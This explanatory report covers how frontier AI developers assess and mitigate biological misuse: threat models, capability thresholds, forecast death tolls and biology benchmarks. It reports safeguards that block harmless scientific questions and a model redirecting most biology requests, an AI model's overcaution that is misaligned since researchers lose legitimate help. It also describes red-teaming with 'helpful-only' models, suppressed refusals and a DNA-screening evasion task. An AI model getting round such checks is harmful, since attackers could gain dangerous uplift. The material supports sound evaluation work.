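# Biological misuse of AI: how developers assess and mitigate it, and whether disclosure should be mandatory

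## How AI could help someone cause a biological catastrophe

Biological misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to help create, obtain or release a harmful biological agent. It falls under biosecurity, the field that aims to prevent such acts, rather than biosafety, which deals with accidents in legitimate research. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for this kind of misuse, add protections, and publish part of what they did. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

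Biology gets this attention more because of how bad an attack could be than because of how likely one is. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes biological misuse as a low-probability, high-impact scenario and gives two reasons for concern. A virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike weapons with local effects. Cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits have also weakened material obstacles that used to protect society, though no one had planned them as safeguards. Biological knowledge is also dual-use, since what helps one person design a vaccine may help another do damage. A developer therefore cannot remove biology from a model without losing much of the model's medical value.

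### Two routes to harm

AI could enable more people to use existing biological threats, or it could help skilled people create worse ones. Sandbrink (2023) was early to draw this distinction, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, and most later work keeps it under other names. Participants at a 2025 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), called the two risks diffusion and amplification. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes them as lowering barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm.

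The worry that AI could widen access to biological weapons stems from how many people weapons programmes used to need. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the American programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people and the Japanese one roughly 3,000. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons with fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars, and failed. If an AI model can stand in for some of the missing specialists, more groups could make such weapons, even without new science. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, described the company's concern similarly in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), saying he was more worried about people replicating what experts already know well than about wholly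 new threats.

Raising the ceiling on harm would help far fewer people, but they could do much more damage. Sandbrink argues that AI-assisted design might eventually yield agents worse than those found in nature, and might change how governments weigh the use of biological weapons. States have had practical reasons not to use them, including the risk of harming their own side. A weapon with more predictable effects would weaken that restraint.

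How much a model helps also varies within each group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. A state laboratory may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement there could matter more in absolute terms because the laboratory already has the staff and equipment to exploit it. A test on beginners therefore gives little information about experts, and vice versa.

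### Chat models, agents and biological design tools

The two kinds of AI system most relevant to biological misuse are large language models and biological design tools. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from enormous quantities of text and answers in ordinary language. An agent is a language model that can also plan, remember, operate other software and carry out a long task with little supervision. A biological design tool learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or generates biological structures. The most famous example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Another, Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, can generate DNA sequences at the scale of whole genomes.

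Sandbrink argued that language models could give more people the ability to cause biological harm, while design tools could raise the maximum harm possible. A search engine returns pages, some of them wrong, which the reader must piece together. A language model can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and point out things the beginner did not know to ask about. Design tools don't teach in this way, but they can search through far more possible proteins than any human team could by hand.

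Design tools are also much harder to control. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Its researchers examined 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so anyone can download and alter them. Frontier developers' protections don't cover those tools. Design tools are currently limited, though. Researchers have used the Evo models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the resulting viruses were viable. But Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments confirmed it. They also warn against assuming that an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, because it is a long way from an organism that can infect, spread and cause disease.

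Language models and biological design tools may matter more in combination than separately. Most advanced design tools require a user who can choose the right tool for the problem, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out that an AI agent could increasingly do this work for the user. Beginners would then gain abilities that only specialists could use before, and specialists could chain several tools into one workflow. Sandbrink had earlier presented the same possibility as a grid, in which language models alone give more people existing abilities, design tools alone increase what the most capable users can do, and both together make those greater abilities available to more people. A developer that tests its chat model without design tools could miss this risk.

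It is less clear how far this has gone. The Frontier Model Forum calls its analysis preliminary, and the evaluations it cites show agents managing the first steps of choosing and operating tools. Even so, the two kinds of system are becoming less distinct. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model specifically for biology and drug discovery that the company introduced in April 2026.

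### The stages of an attack, and why laboratory skill has been a barrier

An attack has to pass through planning, acquisition, production and release, and failure at any stage ends it. A simple expression helps to show what people disagree about. Let N be the number of groups that try, and let each p be the chance of getting through a stage, given success at the stages before it:

expected successful attacks = N × p(planning) × p(acquisition) × p(production) × p(release)

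Nobody knows these values, so the expression is useful only for showing how a change in each factor affects the total. If a group had an even chance of producing a sound plan and AI made success at that stage certain, the total would double, and better planning could raise it no further. If production remained nearly impossible, the total would still be tiny. If AI also doubled the chance of success in production, the total would rise fourfold. AI could also increase N, since Sandbrink notes that more groups may try laboratory work if it merely looks more achievable.

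Production has been the main obstacle largely because it depends on tacit knowledge, which people seldom write down or cannot easily put into words. Experienced biologists can tell by looking when a reaction is ready, and they know which steps in a published protocol don't work as written. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to written protocols but still failed in the lab.

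Sandbrink distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge, and AI should affect some more than others. Somatic knowledge is physical skill gained through practice, such as using a pipette well, and a chat model can do little to provide it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of tricks that someone could explain but nobody has written down. Communal knowledge is divided among specialists in different fields. An assistant trained on a vast scientific literature, and able to troubleshoot from a user's description, might supply much of the last two kinds. Laboratory robots could eventually reduce the need for physical skill as well.

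Researchers still disagree about whether the barrier is as high as biologists have assumed. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight participants in 2024 and saw no benefit from its model, but every participant did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may matter less than many believe, though the evidence is weak because the pilot was so small and the tasks were fairly basic. Chan and colleagues reviewed the larger controlled trials published by September 2026 and concluded that AI helps mainly with digital work and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier.

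### What it means to say that AI adds risk

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the tools they already had, such as internet search. If 10% of a group completed a task using the internet alone, and 15% of a similar group completed it using both the internet and a model, the uplift would be five percentage points. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. It depends on uplift, as well as on how many dangerous people would use the model, what other obstacles they face, and what they would use instead.

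The choice of baseline can change how much risk a model appears to add. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) measures added risk against existing tools, including the internet. Google DeepMind defines one of its danger levels by comparison with a person who uses no generative AI. Once several capable models are on the market, a new one could offer large uplift over a search engine yet add little marginal risk, because a malicious user could already turn to a rival model. A series of releases could therefore raise the risk a great deal even if each one appeared to add little when compared with the models already available.

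A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as leaving hazardous material out of the training data or checking who the user is. A model report is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers usually call it a system card or model card.

### The sceptical reading of 2024

Peppin and colleagues made the fullest case for doubt. They concluded that public evidence did not support the fear that language models help people plan attacks, or the fear that design tools help them make new biological agents. Most of the thirteen were from universities and research institutes, and some were from the AI developers Cohere and Mistral.

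They found four studies on planning, all small or thinly described, and none of those that compared a model with the internet had shown a statistically clear benefit. They found the design tools brittle outside simulations and short of data, because biological data is expensive to produce and often proprietary. Their main objection was to how researchers had framed the question. Information is an early link in what they call the biorisk chain, and they knew of no experiment connecting better information to success at the later links. They cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain, and policymakers to concentrate on models built for biology rather than on every general-purpose model.

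They wrote that dismissing the danger would be irresponsible, but they judged it "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

The studies that found no significant difference were small, so they could have missed a real one, and they tested models that developers soon surpassed. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable complained that the research informing policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. By September 2025, Anthropic was reporting that people with access to its Claude 4 models wrote much better acquisition plans than people with the internet alone. The argument about the chain has held up better. Even a good written plan belongs to the planning stage, and the most recent reviews still find that AI helps mostly with digital work.

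### The turn to precaution in 2025

Developers changed their practice before the dispute was settled. According to CSIS, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of its safety framework, the published policy in which a developer sets capability thresholds and commits to stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed the stricter tier. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was close enough that "we can't rule it out".

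OpenAI took much the same position. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published in June, warned that coming models would probably reach the level it labels High, and rejected waiting for a biological incident before deciding how much protection was enough. In July the company treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level. NTI's *Risky Business* records that OpenAI named two concerns, that AI could help novices and that it could make experts more capable. On 1 August Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached an early alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company added mitigations while it studied the risks further, and acknowledged that a real attacker would still face bottlenecks in materials, equipment and skill.

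These companies said they could not rule out that their models help people make weapons. That is a much weaker claim than saying the models do help, though the announcements are easy to misread that way. This standard places the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, which is reasonable when one error could be catastrophic and the safeguard is reversible. However, the safeguards can also obstruct legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged from the start that its filters might sometimes block harmless scientific questions, and a year later it was still accepting that drawback on a larger scale. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times from September 2026, Anthropic's leading model, Fable, redirects most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considers safer.

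Experts disagree about the size of the risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide a motivated user towards a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk, and notes that some experts think novices are still held back by the difficulty of obtaining equipment and regulated materials and of carrying out the procedures. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists had not reached a consensus. They may not reach one soon, because, as Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told the same newspaper, no one can run the decisive experiment, which would mean letting somebody build a biological weapon.

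Developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, most of which they produce and hold themselves. How well can they assess and reduce the risk with this evidence? How much can outsiders learn from the accounts developers choose to publish, and should the law require developers to publish them?

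## Setting the capability level that triggers safeguards

A capability threshold is the level at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Frameworks usually define it in a sentence or two of ordinary English, and small differences in wording can decide whether a model counts as dangerous.

Developers would ideally limit risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, but they use capability as a substitute. Other industries limit risk directly. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits of this kind more principled, but they judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle a release decision. They would use training compute, the amount of calculation used to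 make a model, only as a first filter, because it is a poor guide to what the model can do. They recommend agreeing on a tolerable level of risk, working out which capabilities would push risk past it, and making those capabilities the trigger. When they wrote, companies had capability thresholds but did not appear to have set risk limits from which to derive them.

### What each choice of words decides

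OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two biological thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this uplift against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without a person once connected to the right equipment.

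OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a model can reach High without being any use to a complete beginner. Microsoft calls someone with a science or engineering education "medium-skilled" and rates a model High if it helps such a person with a known weapon, according to the May 2025 wording in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. Microsoft's Critical level covers helping low-skilled people with known weapons, as well as helping experts with highly dangerous new ones. At OpenAI, helping an unskilled person make a known weapon is not enough for Critical. Readers therefore need each company's definitions to interpret its labels.

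The distinction between known and novel agents corresponds to the one between wider access and worse weapons. OpenAI associates High with more attacks by non-state groups, and Critical with a new threat that could kill millions of people and against which society has few defences. Small differences in wording can also change which models meet a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, while Amazon's covered enabling a non-expert to "reliably" produce *and* deploy one. A model that helped only with acquisition might have met Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's. "Reliably", like "consistently" in Meta's framework, makes a threshold harder to meet, because one lucky success in the laboratory would not be enough.

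The choice of baseline can matter even more. Suppose that 10% of novices could complete some task with the tools of 2021, 30% could do it with the models already on the market, and 33% could do it with a new model. The new model's uplift would be 23 percentage points against the 2021 baseline but only three points against existing models. OpenAI chose a 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2025 threshold used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon compared its models with other publicly available tools. The Frontier Model Forum sees an advantage in a fixed year because it stops the standard from slipping as each release raises the baseline for the next. It also worries that a fixed year may be too inflexible as the wider risk changes, and it leaves the choice of baseline open.

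Developers largely rely on judgement to decide how much help is "significant". Some companies write "meaningful" or "material" instead, and none of these words refers to statistical significance. If a model raised novices' success rate from 2% to 4%, one evaluator could consider that significant because the rate doubled, while another could disagree because only two more people in a hundred succeeded. The Forum acknowledges that this ambiguity leaves the decision to each developer and makes it hard to compare companies. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

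### Where developers draw the line now

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Google DeepMind also has two levels, but both concern the same danger. Its alert threshold gives early warning that a model may be approaching the Critical Capability Level, at which the company considers the capability dangerous.

The table compares these thresholds and shows where recent models stand. OpenAI's entry comes from its classification of GPT-Rosalind-6, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises the companies' own reports on Claude Opus 4.8 and the Gemini models.

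| Developer | Lower level | Higher level | Where recent models stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | **High:** meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the process without people | GPT-Rosalind-6 (October 2026): High |
| Anthropic | **CB-1:** help for people with basic technical backgrounds in pursuing non-novel weapons | **CB-2:** help for experts in pursuing novel weapons | Claude Opus 4.8: safeguards for the lower level, below CB-2 |
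| Google DeepMind | **Alert threshold:** early warning of the higher level | **Critical Capability Level:** significant help for a low-resourced actor that substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties (May 2025 wording) | Gemini 3 Pro: at the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro: below the Critical Capability Level |

GPT-Rosalind-6, a later version of OpenAI's biology model, is available only to organisations that the company approves. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still tests for both the High and Critical levels, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a separate set of biological evaluations for each. The definitions may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its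 framework in August.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are newer than Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true because CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model could give skilled people a great deal of help with known weapons and still fall below that threshold.

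The higher threshold, Critical, also triggers much stricter requirements. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI requires strong security around it and protections against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits in its 2025 framework to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

### Ruling a capability in, and failing to rule it out

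Many biological tests are better at showing that a model lacks a capability than at showing that it has one. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work could hardly guide a novice through it, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is weaker evidence, because a model that answers questions well may still be unable to help a novice succeed in the lab. As models improve and start to score well on these tests, developers lose their grounds for ruling the capability out before they have grounds for ruling it in.

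Developers reached this point in 2025, so OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records a decision to "treat" the launch as High capability rather than a finding that it had reached that level.

A simple calculation shows why a company might act without proof. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, b the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and c their cost, including the legitimate research they obstruct. Safeguards are worthwhile when:

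p × b > c

If b is a hundred times c, any probability above 1% is enough, and a developer no longer reassured by its tests would struggle to claim the probability is lower than that. This reasoning is harder to apply at the Critical level, where c could include the cost of stopping development, which gives a company a much stronger incentive to wait for firm evidence.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as the approach the company had taken to biology a year earlier, and reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September after further tests, concludes that the model did meet the threshold.

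OpenAI applies some of the same caution when it scores biology tests. GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, just below the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicating High capability. But the model refused 9.4% of the questions, and it may have been able to answer them. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, and on this test that score was 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the High mark on three of four evaluations, Infobae reports, and OpenAI kept the High classification. The company cautioned that the tests measure particular abilities and do not fully assess whether a model could help cause biological harm.

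### Anthropic's revised commitment

A threshold matters only if crossing it obliges the developer to act, and under a voluntary framework the developer can change that obligation. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports.

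A reasonable argument for this change is based on marginal risk. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, one company's pause removes little danger and may leave the market to developers with weaker protections. But if every leading company reasons this way, none of them will pause. The new condition is also harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know how far ahead Anthropic is, as well as what its models can do and how good its safeguards are.

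In the revision, Anthropic weakened its promise about what it would do if its biological safeguards proved inadequate, but it kept the safeguards themselves. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, has safeguards equivalent to those the company activated in 2025, according to Marshall and colleagues.

OpenAI separates its voluntary practices from its legal duties more explicitly. In May, it introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law, which it remains free to revise.

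### Marginal risk in expected deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* offers one way to estimate how much risk a dangerous capability could add and how much of that added risk safeguards could remove. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in predicting world events. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

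Multiplying each probability by 100,000 gives a minimum number of expected deaths a year:

| Scenario | Median expert's annual probability | Minimum expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same virus-making scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

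An AI that matched the virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of such an epidemic, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. That death toll is a long-run average, since at an annual risk of 1.5% such an epidemic would happen about once every 67 years.

The 0.4% figure applies to the virus-making scenario, so safeguards would cut expected deaths from 1,250 to 400, removing about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. This reduction would not be due to AI developers alone. The experts assumed that companies had protected their models against jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and that the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

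The survey counted only epidemics that killed at least 100,000 people, so the death tolls are minimums. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that is 850 additional expected deaths a year. The paper estimates 12,000, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the assumed size of the epidemic changes the result by a factor of 14. The survey also leaves out smaller attacks that developers would still consider catastrophic. OpenAI, for example, counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe harm.

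These probabilities are weak evidence. They are informed guesses about an event with almost no track record, and the median doesn't show how much people disagree. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about a similar outbreak for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and again found a median of 0.3%. But the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, which means five to 1,000 expected deaths a year if each outbreak kills 100,000 people. Their definition also included accidental releases, so part of this baseline has nothing to do with misuse.

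People also may not revise their estimates as they predict they will. Most participants in the first survey expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk for 2028 was now about 1.5%, yet the later survey's median was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, but it gives some reason to doubt that "what if" forecasts reliably indicate what people will believe once the condition is met. After learning that AI had given novices no significant advantage in a laboratory trial, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median to 0.2%.

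Suppose a regulator nevertheless allowed AI to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk. By the median forecasts, the added risk in the virus-making scenario would far exceed that limit without safeguards and just meet it with them. But a quarter of the forecasters in the later survey put the entire baseline risk at 0.005% or less, a twentieth of the limit. Estimates that vary this widely can help a developer decide which capabilities need a threshold, but they can't show that a particular model stays within a numerical limit.

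## Testing a model with benchmarks and expert red-teaming

Developers mostly use benchmarks and red-teaming to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can run on any model and score the same way each time, which makes it easy to repeat the test and compare models. In red-teaming, experts play the part of a malicious user and follow up on the model's answers, so they can uncover a danger that nobody thought to write a question about. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes both methods from controlled studies, which measure what people achieve with a model's help.

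### From a threat model to a score

Testing starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack, how they would do it and where they would get stuck. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices and known threats. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assumes that a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so all four of its tests for High cover those skills. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI assumes that experts struggle with creative ideas and with designing new pathogens, and it tests whether the model can predict the results of biological experiments. Even an excellent test will measure the wrong thing if these assumptions are wrong, for example if it covers troubleshooting but novices mostly fail to obtain materials.

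Testers then need a version of the model that will answer dangerous requests. Developers train their public models to refuse these, so for testing they prepare a "helpful-only" version without this training and switch off the classifiers, the separate models that block dangerous prompts and answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of both versions of OpenAI's flagship model before Astra. The version meant for launch refused a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, while the helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that task.

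The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to get the model's best performance. They can reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer, give it software tools, or improve the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working through a long task. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the highest reasoning effort but still treats the results as a lower bound, because extra training or a better harness might improve performance.

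A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but written answers need either an expert or a second model with a marking scheme. Using a model is much cheaper, but its reliability is uncertain. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues tried this on step-by-step laboratory instructions and concluded that their grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study.

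Finally, testers compare the model with people. On several tests, OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert score as an "indicative threshold", which suggests High capability but doesn't prove it. The groups of experts are small. One test has a baseline of 19 scientists with doctorates and another has only 12, so the 80th percentile in the smaller group is roughly the third-best score.

### What the main tests measure

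The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, some with images. SecureBio, which created the test, chose methods with dual-use potential but left out openly hazardous material. Each question ends with four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to the research institute Epoch AI, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

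That average looks low partly because of the marking. If a question has k statements, and someone judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, then:

chance of credit = q^k

With six statements, a person who is right about 80% of them would score 26%, and one who is right about 90% would score 53%. The experts' average is close to the first figure, and recent models score close to the second. A model can therefore double the experts' score while being only modestly better at judging individual statements.

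LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests general skills in biology research. Two of its parts are especially relevant to misuse. In the protocol questions, the model has to work out how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and in the cloning questions, it has to plan several steps for copying and joining DNA. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice protocol questions so that the model has to write its own answer, which is harder because it can't rule out wrong options.

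OpenAI's other two tests for High use material that has never been published. One has 60 multiple-choice questions, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, about things people normally learn only from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves. The other, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about 52 protocols that scientists transcribed from their own work and then altered to include realistic mistakes. The table shows how Astra did in September 2026, according to OpenAI.

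| Test | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| LAB-Bench protocol questions, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The 80% mark is a group score based on the experts' most common answer to each question, while the other three are roughly 80th-percentile scores. After the adjustment for refusals, Astra passed three of the four marks, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. It missed the mark for published protocols, which is surprising because a model trained on the scientific literature might be expected to do best on them. The errors in those questions may be so obvious that experts also catch them easily, which would raise the human mark.

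Long-form questions come closer to what a malicious user would ask for, since the model has to produce a full written answer. They can cover each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Recent models scored between 0.79 and 1.00 out of 1 on Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, according to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. SecureBio's World-Class Bio leaves more room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on its 96 open questions, which test knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

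Newer benchmarks test what an agent can do with software. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces ABC-Bench, which has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, evading the screening of DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. Every model tested outscored the median PhD biologist on all three. But all three tasks involved programming, the experts' most consistent weakness. The experts came closest to the models on the screening task, which has no published method and calls for more biological creativity.

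OpenAI now uses four prediction tests for the Critical threshold, three of them new and built on unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function, and in another it forecasts how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. Astra fell short of the mark on all four. It came closest when predicting the packaging ability of virus shell variants, scoring 0.53 against a mark of 0.60. Three of the marks are provisional because OpenAI says they are difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

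### SecureBio's index and the effect of refusals

With so many tests, it is hard to tell at a glance whether models are becoming more capable overall. SecureBio combines several of them into one number, the Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In simplified form:

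expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula lets researchers compare models that have not all taken the same tests, and a high score on a hard benchmark indicates more ability than the same score on an easy one.

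The index has risen clearly across generations of models, but some newer models score below older ones in the same family. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* attributes this to safeguards that make the newer models refuse risky biology tasks. Suppose an older model answers every question and gets 50% right, while its successor refuses 30% and gets 60% of the rest right. If refusals count as failures, the successor scores 42%, and readers might wrongly conclude that it knows less biology.

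Testers can count a refusal as wrong, leave it out, or count it as right, and the choice can decide whether a model passes. On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, Astra's results are consistent with 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. That gives a score of 63% if testers count refusals as wrong, 86% if they leave them out, and 90% if they count them as right. The expert mark is 80%. OpenAI counts refusals as right, as it did with GPT-Rosalind-6, while SecureBio generally leaves them out.

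Excluding refusals can also distort a score, since the questions a model refuses may be harder than the ones it answers. Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, but it had refused over 90% of the questions, so its score is based on a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Scores sometimes fall for reasons other than refusals. Astra scored 61.6% on World-Class Bio, down from its predecessor's 67.6%, even though SecureBio had excluded refusals from both scores.

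### A benchmark built around the stages of an attack

Most of these tests measure scientific skills that an attacker might need, but a total score can hide how those skills fit together. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that fails 75% of a benchmark but whose correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task, which would make its low score misleading. The researchers, from Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, also object that existing benchmarks do not distinguish between a small terrorist cell and a state laboratory, and leave out non-biological parts of an attack, such as choosing a target. Many benchmarks also reward correct answers that an ordinary search would supply.

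Their alternative, published in December 2025, starts from an attack and divides it into broad categories, then elements, tasks, the questions an attacker would have at each task, and finally the prompts given to the model, so testers can trace a worrying answer back to the part of an attack it would help with. The first version covers only bacteria and has 1,010 prompts, which the team selected because people could not easily answer them with traditional search tools.

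Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tested the benchmark on an unnamed open model. After they took steps to suppress its refusals, 15 experts in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations rated 942 responses. The responses were usually accurate but often incomplete, averaging 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy and 4.8 for completeness. Only 10% met the lower of two thresholds for accuracy, completeness and danger at once, and 1% met the higher. The team judged the risk relatively low and found it fairly evenly spread across the stages of an attack.

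The results need some caution because no one tried to use the answers, so the study infers uplift from how hard it is to find the same information by search. The figures are also inconsistent. On a looser measure, which counts answers that are either dangerous or both accurate and complete, the paper gives 47.6% overall but at least 75.9% in every category, and an overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every category. The final grade of B+ depends partly on that 47.6%. The 10% figure does not have this problem, and it supports the finding that accurate answers were much more common than answers complete and dangerous enough to cause concern.

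### Expert red-teaming

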